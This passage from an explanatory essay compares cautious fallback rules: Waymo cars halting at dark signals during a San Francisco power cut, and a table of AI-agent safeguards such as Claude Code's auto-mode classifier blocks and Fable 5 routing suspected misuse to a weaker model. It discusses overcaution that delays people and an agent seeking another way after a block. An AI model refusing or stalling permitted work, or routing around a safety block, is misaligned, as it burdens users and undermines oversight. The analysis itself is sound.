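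A team large enough for an ordinary day can be far too small when every car needs help for the same reason. Suppose each of the 829 cars normally asks for help once every ten hours, and each reply takes a person two minutes. The requests would keep about three people busy on average. If traffic lights lost power and each car asked three times an hour, the requests would occupy about 83 people. Waymo's early policy of having cars ask for help had worked in smaller power cuts, and the individual requests may have been just as reasonable in the larger one.

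The fallback becomes more dangerous as the fleet grows. One stationary car is a nuisance, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of them could block rescuers after an earthquake or during a fire. Suspending the service didn't solve the problem immediately. Waymo reported suspending it at 5.55 p.m., but the city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m.

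Waymo then said it would send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It explained that it had introduced the confirmation requests in its early days "out of an abundance of caution". Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) also reported the planned change.

Fewer requests could mean that the cars are better informed or that they have a lower standard for going ahead. News of a power cut would help a car that used to ask because it couldn't tell whether a signal was dark or its camera had failed to detect the light, but would help much less if the car asked because it couldn't predict what other drivers would do. As with a reporter that starts to decline less often, outsiders could distinguish the two explanations only if they knew how often the cars' own choices at dark signals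 were wrong before and after the update.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption and described a new system for handling the most urgent problems first. Its representatives declined to say how many remote operators it had per car, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Without that ratio, the city can't easily judge whether the next surge of requests would overwhelm the staff again.

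### Who waits, and who can change the rule

| System | Trigger | Fallback | Limit | Who bears the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, after a block | The classifier judges an action dangerous or unauthorised | The agent looks for another way | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, then the user decides | The user, usually for one retry |
| Auto mode, with no verdict from the server | The check fails or returns nothing readable | Deny the action, sometimes wait and retry | 10 responses in a row, then the agent stops | The user |
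| Informed abstention (prototype) | Missing information, confirmation or approval | Ask, check or hand over | One limited check, then a person | The user or operator who has to reply |
| Fable 5 | The request looks like possible misuse | A weaker model answers | None announced | Nobody waits, but users in some fields get weaker answers |
| Waymo in December 2025 | The car is unsure at a dark signal | Stop and ask remote staff | None announced, until Waymo suspended the service | Passengers, other traffic and emergency crews |

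How people respond to a cautious rule that delays them depends partly on whether they can change it. Claude Code's users could switch off the prompts that annoyed them, and many did. They also bear much of the harm if the agent deletes their files, although colleagues and customers may suffer too. Fable 5's users can't turn off its classifiers, so they have to complain, apply for special access or use another company's model.

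The ambulance crew in San Francisco could not change a setting or switch to a competing service. The mayor put pressure on Waymo by contacting the company during the power cut, and the city's supervisors and SFMTA added to it later. SFMTA has asked California's regulators to make companies write emergency plans, consult the city about them and test them in exercises, with greater requirements for larger fleets. The cars could still stop when they are unsure, but the company would be responsible for getting them out of the way.
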